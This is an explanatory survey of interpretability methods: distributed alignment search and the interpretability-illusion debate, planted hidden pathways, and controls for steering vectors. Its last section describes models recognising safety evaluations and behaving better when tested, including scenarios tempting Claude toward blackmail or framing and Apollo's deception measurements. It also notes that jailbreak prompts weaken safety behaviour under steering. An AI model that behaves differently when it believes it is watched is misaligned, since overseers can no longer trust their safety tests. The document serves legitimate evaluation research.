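Erasing a direction tests whether a model needs the information stored there. Researchers can also change the information's value, by patching along a single direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

The new activation has the source's value along v and keeps the part of h perpendicular to v. Causal tracing replaces all of h. If v encodes whether a subject is singular or plural, a patch from a plural sentence should make the model write "are" where it would have written "is".

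The difficulty is finding v. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns it in three steps:

1. Researchers propose a simple algorithm that the network might implement, with an intermediate variable such as "which name came first".
2. For many pairs of inputs, they work out what the algorithm would output on one input if the variable had its value from the other.
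3. They patch along v between the same inputs and adjust v by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of patches on new inputs that produce the output the algorithm predicts. DAS can also learn a subspace of several directions, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) added a version that learns how many to use.

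Gradient descent selects the direction v for its effect on the output, so a good score shows that patching along v can produce the predicted behaviour. Researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the model itself uses v.

### How a patch can open an unused pathway

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. Patching along either coordinate alone changes nothing. Now take h = (1, 0), a source of (−1, 0) and the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

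v·h = 1/√2 and v·h_source = −1/√2

h′ = (1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, so the output changes. Patching along the diagonal turns a difference in the first coordinate, which distinguishes the inputs, into a change in the second, which affects the output, although the model never connects the two. Copying the whole source activation would give (−1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

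Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch moves the activation along the dormant direction in proportion to cos α · sin α, which is greatest at 45 degrees. Optimising v for the largest effect will therefore tend to mix the two directions equally.

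MLPs have plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values, and an output matrix turns them into a 768-dimensional vector that is added to the residual stream. The matrix's nullspace therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the hidden values within it have no effect on the output. The hidden values can still vary with the input along those dimensions.

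### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the sentences about John and Mary. According to the published circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but contributes little. The researchers used DAS to learn one position direction in that MLP's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

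They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the repeated name on average. To check for the illusion, they removed the part of each direction that does not affect later computation and patched along the rest. For the MLP, they removed the part in the nullspace. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so there they removed the part that does not affect the three main name-copying heads.

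| Patched | MLP: reduction | MLP: IIA | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

As in the two-coordinate example, the MLP direction loses most of its effect without a part that can't affect the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.04 for random directions. Learning 100 dimensions instead of one gave the same contrast. Removing the ignored part of the MLP subspace cut the reduction from 62% to 17%, while the reduction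 for the residual-stream subspace went from 190% to 200%.

They also ran DAS on the hidden values of an MLP with random weights. To keep the model working, they left the real MLP's output in place and added only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the original one. The original direction's success is therefore poor evidence about anything the real MLP learned.

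Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall. For 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, they learned directions that could make the model complete a statement about one subject with the answer for another. The effect disappeared when they removed the nullspace part or patched the whole MLP. They also showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP. This intervention also stops working without its nullspace part. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing found little, because an edit can open an unused pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact.

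### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these directions as real facts about distributed representations.

Their main argument is that the nullspace check can reject good explanations. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and nothing requires a genuine representation to avoid those directions. They demonstrate this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies its input x:

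x → h = (x, 0, x) → y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the true carrier of the signal and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an illusory direction, although patching along either makes the network output the source's input. Wu and colleagues remove the nullspace part of the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), which leaves the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so if x is 1 and the source's input is 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

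The accepted direction keeps only 20% of its effect because removing the nullspace part shortens the vector, and the calculation doesn't rescale it. Wu and colleagues expect the effect to shrink further if the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, but rescaling restores the full effect. It does the same for the supposedly illusory direction, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction in h, and both vectors point along it once the nullspace part is removed. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%. The check therefore can't separate good from bad directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point, although their calculation needs correcting. The check is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the output matrix passes on 768 dimensions.

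The distinction also depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction the carrier and other directions disconnected or dormant. To call a direction illusory in a real model, they have to assume that the boundaries between components such as attention heads and MLPs are meaningful. They defend this assumption by pointing out that heads and MLPs often do different jobs.

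Wu and colleagues also think the experimental evidence is weak. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of the test sentences right, so they interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. In their earlier study of Alpaca-7B, DAS reached about 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input. They add that a large percentage reduction in logit difference can reflect a tiny change in the model's output. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

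That warning is correct in general, but GPT-2 small isn't close to evenly split between the two names on this task. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since circuits usually spread a signal over several, and that three such components together would change the answer.

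The factual recall experiment is easier to criticise because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this tests only the uninteresting hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer. They add that the directions would probably not work for other facts.

### What the dispute means for published alignments

Wu and colleagues still consider an alignment with high IIA on new inputs good evidence. Makelov and colleagues still recommend DAS, but in the residual stream, because everything that earlier components write at a token has to pass through it. They also recommend checking how other components write and use the direction it finds.

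The two teams also agree about where GPT-2 small represents the name's position. Wu and colleagues' replication reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, compared with 4% in the MLP. The published alignments most in doubt are therefore those that rely on patching inside an MLP without checking how the patch works.

They still disagree about what a successful patch in such a place means. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation, and that the MLP could contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They think such cancellation is unlikely, because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Their random-weight experiment is the best evidence for their side, because a direction that works equally well in a random MLP can hardly show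 anything about the MLP itself, though it may show what the rest of the network would respond to.

### When unusual activations are harmless

The patched state (0, −1) in the two-coordinate example is an off-distribution activation. Satchel Grant and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even combining coordinates from two ordinary activations can take the result off-distribution. If activations fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 41% further from the centre than the furthest real activation.

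Grant and colleagues consider such a divergence harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural nullspace, the set of changes that do not affect the output on the inputs in question. It can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, any part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. They give an example with three hidden units, in which a positive total means class A. Adding the mean difference between the classes changes the classification of both class-B inputs to class A. For one of them, the whole change comes from a unit that no ordinary input activates.

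The experiment still shows that the vector can control the classification, but it doesn't show that the network normally classifies inputs this way. A patch that looks harmless in one context may also change the output in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing patches in several contexts.

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values of the algorithm's variables. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, alignments with less divergence worked better on classes they had not been trained on. But the penalty also reduces harmless divergence, and the researchers had no general way to identify the harmful kind.

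Distance from natural activations is a poor way to tell whether a patch succeeded for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches depended on them. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

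When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied on the planted pathways, for the three types that push individual neurons outside their normal range. On subject–verb agreement, the share was 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B but at most 7% in GPT-2 small, which has a strong signal of its own for that task. Because the pathways were planted, these figures don't measure how often trained models contain such shortcuts.

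Liu and Chen's own test restricts neurons downstream of the patch to the ranges they show on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. That is reassuring about ordinary practice, but the test rarely detects unusual combinations of neurons that each stay within their range. It caught at most 2.6% of planted cases of this kind, compared with 80% to 94% of those with out-of-range neurons.

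### Maps flexible enough to fit an untrained network

Standard DAS is linear. It rotates the activation and swaps some of the resulting coordinates. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens when the map between activations and the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function.

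Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map can align any algorithm with any network that solves the same task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output remains reachable from every layer. Roughly, each activation then identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would output and supply an activation that produces that answer. They describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

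The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. The maps were reversible neural networks. On a yes-or-no task about whether two pairs of vectors match, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in a small untrained network. On the task with John and Mary, maps reached 100% in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest of these models began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage of training.

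Linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely and approached perfect alignment only late in training. This makes ordinary DAS more credible, but its results depend on the assumption that the model stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues favour that assumption here, though they say they can't justify it formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

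The flexible maps' IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common, which revealed some of the overfitting. In practice, flexible maps also didn't fit every algorithm. For one algorithm in the yes-or-no task, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they used.

### Giving the control the same freedom

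An isotropic random direction is far too weak a control for a learned one. In the 3,072-dimensional hidden layer of a GPT-2 small MLP, patching along a random direction typically moves the activation by only about 2% of its distance from the source activation. Almost any trained direction will have a larger effect than this control, including one that works through a pathway the model does not normally use.

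A fair control repeats the search where the claimed mechanism is absent, with the same kind of map, number of dimensions, training data and optimisation. Examples include Makelov and colleagues' random MLP, Sutter and colleagues' untrained networks, and the edits that Wang and Veitch optimised at random attention heads. Each control did about as well as the original, or better. A control can also keep the trained network and change the task. Probing researchers use control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise, and Sutter and colleagues note that others have applied this idea to causal abstraction.

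In a third approach, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, namely the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 main axes of variation. In GPT-2 small with planted out-of-range pathways, this restricted search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of pronoun examples, always through a planted pathway. Without planted pathways, it succeeded on about 1%.

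A control of this type may succeed because the search found more of the genuine signal. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main axis in the unmodified Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, which suggests that the real signal extends beyond the excluded axis. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement did rely heavily on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these 49 cases only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model and later layers may have responded to the test itself.

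## Steering vectors compared with random directions of equal norm

The standard control for a steering vector is a random direction of the same norm (Euclidean length), but several experiments from 2026 suggest that this control is too weak. It looks fairer for steering vectors, which usually come from simple arithmetic on activations, than for distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for its effect on the output.

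### Contrastive activation addition and its usual control

For n pairs of texts, in which xᵢ⁺ shows the behaviour and xᵢ⁻ does not, Luo and colleagues write contrastive activation addition (CAA) as

dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)

d̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ

v = d̄ / ‖d̄‖

h′ = h + c·v

where h(x) is the residual-stream activation at the last token of x in a chosen layer. They add c·v at every token after the prompt. Averaging over pairs cancels most of what varies from pair to pair, such as the topic, and keeps whatever differs consistently between the two sides. That should include the behaviour, but it also includes anything that always accompanies the behaviour in the chosen texts.

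In the standard control, researchers replace v with an isotropic random direction and keep c the same. If v has the larger effect, length alone can't explain the result, but many other explanations remain.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives an example with function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a particular task. In a Qwen model, the vector for the tested task had an effect of 0.544 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.175 for a random direction of equal norm. But three structured comparison directions, also of equal norm, had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. If the random direction had been the only control, the tested vector would have looked specific to its task. In a Llama model, the tested vector did seem specific, with an effect of 0.824 compared with at most 0.085 for any comparison direction.

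### From equal norm to equal disruption

A random direction can also be a weak control because it disrupts the model less than a steering vector of the same norm. Luo and colleagues correct for this by matching the two on off-target KL divergence, measured on neutral prompts.

Without a push, κ is zero. It can't be negative, so it is at its minimum there, and its slope with respect to c is zero. The first term that matters for a small push is therefore the quadratic one:

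κ ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

F, the matrix of the output's sensitivities, is the Fisher information matrix. For a small push, the change in a behaviour score s is

Δs ≈ c · vᵀ∇s

where ∇s is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the first equation for c and substituting it into the second gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

Comparing directions at equal norm ranks them by vᵀ∇s alone, while matching them on off-target KL ranks them by how much they change the behaviour relative to how much they disrupt everything else.

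Matching directions by norm and matching them by KL can rank the same directions differently. Suppose one direction has vᵀ∇s = 2 and vᵀFv = 4, and another has vᵀ∇s = 1 and vᵀFv = 0.25. The first has twice the effect of the second at equal norm but half the effect at equal KL, because a step along the second can be four times as long for the same KL.

Luo and colleagues measure the KL divergence directly rather than relying on the approximation. For each direction, they search for the strength that produces a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 generated tokens. They use only the neutral prompts in this search, so they can't tune the strength to the behaviour.

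The match holds only for the prompts used to measure it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used learned vectors to stop four models from refusing harmless requests, and adapted the methods to preserve refusals of harmful ones. On plain harmful requests, the models' safety scores changed by between −10 and +5 points. When the same requests came with jailbreak prompts (text designed to bypass a model's safeguards), the scores fell by 5 to 30 points. Two directions that match on neutral prompts could likewise differ on jailbreak prompts. Steering with a random control direction can also weaken safety behaviour.

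### The audit of an anti-sycophancy vector

Luo and colleagues applied the matching to a CAA vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They steered at layer 28 and measured the average change in a logit difference between two answers over 128 questions. The CAA vector raised it by 4.23. They then tested 320 directions from each of their three null families at the same off-target KL: isotropic directions, directions within the top eight principal components (the PCA subspace), and sign-randomised directions, which are the vectors with scrambled labels:

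v_shuf = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ

Each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which is equivalent to swapping the labels within about half of the pairs. Luo and colleagues decided in advance to count the average effect as specific only if it differed from every family with a p-value below 0.01, after correcting for testing three families.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above the CAA vector | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with CAA | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
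|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The CAA vector passed against the isotropic and PCA-subspace directions but narrowly failed against the sign-randomised ones. It beat 316 of the 320 sign-randomised draws, which would have been enough to pass at the more common threshold of 0.05.

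Isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect. If the score responded linearly to perturbations, opposite directions would have opposite effects and the isotropic average would be close to zero. The positive average therefore suggests that almost any disruption moves this score towards the desired answer.

Reversing the CAA vector changed the score by −3.90, nearly the opposite of the original vector's +4.23. Half the difference between the two sizes, about 0.17, is common to both directions, so nearly all of the effect depends on which way the vector points. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 26.5% from the CAA vector's effect as the share due to disruption.

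The audit also included a stricter test of the questions that steering affected worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.50, so about one question in twenty moved at least that far in the wrong direction. That result was not clearly different from those of any of the three families, even the isotropic one. The overall verdict on specificity was therefore negative, although Luo and colleagues don't know how large an improvement this test could have detected.

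### Why scrambled labels preserve much of the direction

Random swaps can leave much of the tested direction in individual sign-randomised vectors, even though these vectors average out to zero. A quarter of the draws had a cosine above 0.5 with the CAA vector, and one in twenty had about 0.9 or more. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage.

To see where it comes from, let u be the unit vector along d̄, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of pair i's difference that lies along it. The component of v_shuf along u is

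(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢpᵢ

The signs are independent, so this sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of rms(p)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The signs also make the cross terms cancel on average in the squared length of v_shuf, so its length is about rms(‖d‖)/√n. The cosine is the first quantity divided by the second. The factor √n drops out, which leaves

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

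Suppose each pair difference has a length of 10 and a component of 6 along u. With 100 pairs, a sign-randomised vector typically has a component of about 0.6 along u and a length of about 1. With 10,000 pairs, these fall to about 0.06 and 0.1. The cosine with u is typically about 0.6 in both cases, so collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the leakage.

In the audited case, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Luo and colleagues also simulated sign-randomised vectors for 21 combinations of text pairs, layers and models from two related series of Qwen models. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.440 to 0.921, and its correlation with A was 0.979. The derivation assumes that the length of v_shuf stays close to its typical value, so A is less accurate when the pair differences vary a lot in length.

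The randomisation test remains valid even if vectors computed from shuffled labels partly align with the real steering vector. The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the labels within a pair would make no difference if the claimed effect were absent. The real labelling would then be one of many equally likely sign patterns, with a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%, however closely the resulting vectors align.

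The leakage matters when the effect is real, because some draws point in nearly the same direction as the tested vector and so have nearly the same effect. All four draws that beat the CAA vector had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93. To pass at the 1% level, the vector had to beat almost all of these similar draws, so its narrow failure is weak evidence that it lacks a specific effect. The failure does rule out the stronger claim that this vector clearly outperforms others made from the same pairs.

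Luo and colleagues also planted artificial directions with a known cosine to the behaviour gradient. Their detection rule required most of these directions to exceed the 95th percentile of all three families. Directions with a cosine of 0.20 met this rule, but those with a cosine of 0.15 did not. The CAA vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.154, so the combined test would probably miss a direction about as closely aligned with the gradient as the CAA vector.

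When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 directions, the effect rose quickly with alignment and then levelled off:

| Average cosine with the CAA vector | Effect, as a share of the CAA vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine of 0.3 to the CAA vector are about 73 degrees away from it, yet they had nearly three quarters of its effect. This was a larger effect than 95% of isotropic directions had. Passing an isotropic control is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right direction rather than one loosely related to it. The three families in the table differ in more than alignment, and the table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact shape of the curve may not hold in other settings.

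### Positive controls

A failed test means little if no vector could have passed it, so Luo and colleagues ran the full procedure, including the part about the worst-affected items, on vectors that should have a clear effect. One type, which makes a model continue English text in French, passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against 999 draws from each family. A vector for making text less toxic, which they expected to be weaker, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

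Luo and colleagues scrambled the labels differently for these controls, swapping exactly eight pairs in every block of 16 instead of choosing each sign independently. If each difference dᵢ is written as the average d̄ plus a remainder, equal numbers of plus and minus signs cancel d̄ completely. Independent signs are usually slightly unequal in number, which leaves some of d̄ behind. The balanced draws should therefore overlap less with the tested vector, though Luo and colleagues didn't measure their overlap. The French vectors show that a strong effect can pass the full procedure, but their control differed from the one used for the anti-sycophancy vector.

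None of the three passes survived a conservative sensitivity analysis that allowed for a small departure from exchangeability.

### Controls that average zero

*How Far Can You Steer?*, from November 2026, seems to contradict the audit, because its label-shuffled controls had almost no effect on average. The paper covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It uses validation data to choose the layer and strength of each CAA vector, then measures the effect on new questions. At each of the 109 settings, it draws 20 controls of each type.

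All three types of control averaged close to zero, against 0.124 for the CAA vectors, but their spreads differed widely. These are the shares of settings at which the CAA vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls:

| Control | Average effect of the control | CAA vector above the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal norm, isotropic | 0.001 | 96% |
| Equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |
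| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 73% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the CAA vectors beat the label-shuffled controls by this standard at only 53% of settings. The 97.5th percentile of only 20 draws is close to the highest value, so the paper treats these shares as descriptive and not as significance tests.

A set of controls can average zero because its members have no effect, or because they have large effects in opposite directions. Shuffling labels produces large effects that roughly cancel, because each pattern of signs is as likely as its opposite, which gives the reversed vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that effects are proportional to the cosines from Luo and colleagues' audit. Isotropic and sign-randomised controls would then both average zero, but the CAA vector would lie 71 standard deviations above the isotropic average and only 1.7 above the sign-randomised one.

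Isotropic directions averaged 26.5% of the CAA effect in Luo and colleagues' audit, but about 1% in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Part of the gap may come from how the second paper averages its results. It steers each behaviour both up and down, and counts a change as positive if it goes in the intended direction. If disruption always lowers a score, a control's effect is counted as positive when the aim is to lower the score and negative when the aim is to raise it, so the two offset each other in the average. The papers also differ in their models, steering strengths and measures, which may contribute to the gap.

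The controls used the layer and strength that had worked best for the CAA vector. Testing on new questions guards against choosing vectors that did well by chance, and the average gain barely changed, from 0.125 on the validation questions to 0.124 on the new ones. But it doesn't show whether the random directions would have worked better at other layers.

### Strength changes both the effect and the control

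*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* shows how a random direction's own effect can alter a conclusion. The experiment steered OLMo 3.1 32B towards or away from story events that change social relationships, with 100 stories per condition. At the two highest strengths, the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The steering direction's effects at these strengths were:

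| Strength and aim | Compared with no steering | Compared with the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 16, more social events | +17.1 points | +23.7 points |
| 16, fewer social events | −24.4 points | −17.8 points |
| 32, more social events | +26.1 points | +33.9 points |
| 32, fewer social events | −32.7 points | −24.9 points |

The steering direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* can both add and remove social events, whether the baseline is no steering or a random direction. It looks better at removing them when compared with no steering, but better at adding them when compared with the random direction. The paper uses only one random direction, so it is unclear which result is typical.

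The same coefficient can also produce a large perturbation in one model and a small one in another, which can confound comparisons between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. The norms of the unscaled vectors were 12% to 27% of the residual stream's norm, with no consistent relation to model size. With a fixed coefficient, larger models nevertheless appeared easier to steer.

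Wu and colleagues then set each push to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's length:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · v

They also chose the layer and the value of c using some of the concepts and tested them on others. The apparent growth with model size was no longer significant, at 0.31 per doubling (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), though the interval still allows for a moderate increase. The units were not the only cause, since a more specific measure of the effect was enough to make the trend insignificant even with unscaled vectors. Scaling by the residual stream makes lengths comparable across models, but, like norm-matching, it lets vᵀFv vary.

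All these corrections assume that a vector's direction determines which effect it has and that its norm determines how strong the effect is. Hewitt (2026) reports a counterexample in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on the norm it is scaled to. Hewitt also learned two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

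A comparison at a single norm supports a claim about that norm only. If a steering vector produces more of a behaviour than random vectors do at norm 8, the same vector scaled to norm 4 might not produce half as much of that behaviour, or any of it.

One objection is that vectors optimised to behave strangely reveal little about those made by averaging activations. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are also odd, and that learned vectors often steer better. Hewitt thinks anyone who considers the distinction important should define "natural" precisely enough to exclude the counterexamples. That request is fair, but the experiment shows only that strangely behaving vectors exist, not how often a CAA vector's meaning changes with strength. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may really be linear.

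### Vectors that follow answer labels instead of meaning

A vector can also outperform every random direction because it encodes the format of the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given context as taboo, normal or expected. The paper built CAA vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected, the vector for "expected" should favour A if it steers towards the meaning, but still favour C if it steers towards the letter.

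With the original letters, the steering vectors moved the score by 4.63 in the intended direction. Under the five other assignments, they moved it by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the original letter, but by only −0.97 to 2.18 towards the original meaning. Gao and colleagues had subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal norm from all these figures, but this standard control did not reveal that the steering vectors' effect depended mostly on the letters.

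The letter effect came from a small part of each vector. Gao and colleagues found the few directions that most strongly changed the model's preference between the option letters. The part of the vector along these directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. Removing the letter part did not make the vectors follow meaning any better. When they took the activations from a point in the prompt before the answer options appeared, the letter effect almost vanished.

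The vectors don't always follow letters more than meaning. In a test that also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols, the vectors in Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more, unlike those in the other three models. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the vectors followed meaning more on average under all five reassignments. But those vectors came from middle layers, and on NormBank the letters dominated only in later layers, so the choice of layer may explain some of the difference.

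Some researchers now remove the letter component before steering. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) did this in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, where they steered models' choices in two-player games.

Luo and colleagues' audit has a similar ambiguity. In their text pairs, the desired answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Scrambling the labels removes both the consistent difference in sycophancy and the consistent difference between "No" and "Yes". Even if the steering vector had clearly outperformed sign-randomised directions, the result would not have shown which difference was responsible. A vector built from text pairs that also differ in "No" and "Yes" but are unrelated to sycophancy would be a closer control.

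One experiment tested whether steering vectors reduced sycophancy or made models disagree with users in general. It used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were each scored in two ways, and steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong. When the user was right, it lowered three of the four too much. The vectors seemed to increase disagreement in general, which would look like reduced sycophancy in any test that only included mistaken users.

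Results can also differ when models answer in free text. Three people rated written answers to the same prompts, and by their ratings steering made DeepSeek correct wrong users 17 percentage points more often without making it contradict users who were right. Qwen barely changed, although it had done better on one of the two scores.

Gao and colleagues found that a published CAA refusal vector for Llama 2 strongly affected multiple-choice answers but didn't increase refusals in free text, while a published sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports that steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score in free text, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. One would expect this if disruption mattered more than direction, but the paper compared its vectors with random directions only on multiple-choice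 questions.

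## Steering against evaluation awareness and control vectors that change behaviour

Developers also use steering vectors to check their own safety tests. A weak control in these checks can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, just before the developer decides whether to release it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour as a result. The awareness is verbalised if the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and unverbalised if the model represents the situation as a test without mentioning it.

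Evaluation awareness has already made some results hard to use. Anthropic tests its Claude models with scenarios that tempt them to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. It explained that it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't is a poor way to measure the effect of evaluation awareness. In Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, runs with verbalised awareness contained less deception overall, but there was no consistent relationship within individual test environments. Suppose that in one environment the model mentions a test in 80 of 100 runs, and 2% of runs are deceptive whether it mentions the test or not. In a second environment, it mentions a test in 10 of 100 runs,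 and 20% are deceptive either way. The pooled deception rate is 4% with awareness and 17% without, although awareness has no effect in either environment.

Steering seems to avoid this problem, because researchers can change the awareness and leave the scenario alone.

### Anthropic's experiments on Claude

Researchers suppress evaluation awareness by subtracting a steering vector that points from ordinary use towards testing. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

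Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (a system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) covers this experiment in two settings: honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, and longer conversations with an automated auditor. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, some of the vectors came from sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, and others came from contrasts between statements that a scenario was fictional and statements that it was real. Both the model's verbalised awareness and the activity of the evaluation-related features had increased during training.

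The unsteered model showed no misaligned behaviour on these alignment tests, but subtracting an evaluation vector raised the rate to roughly 8%. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased only in some cases and that the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

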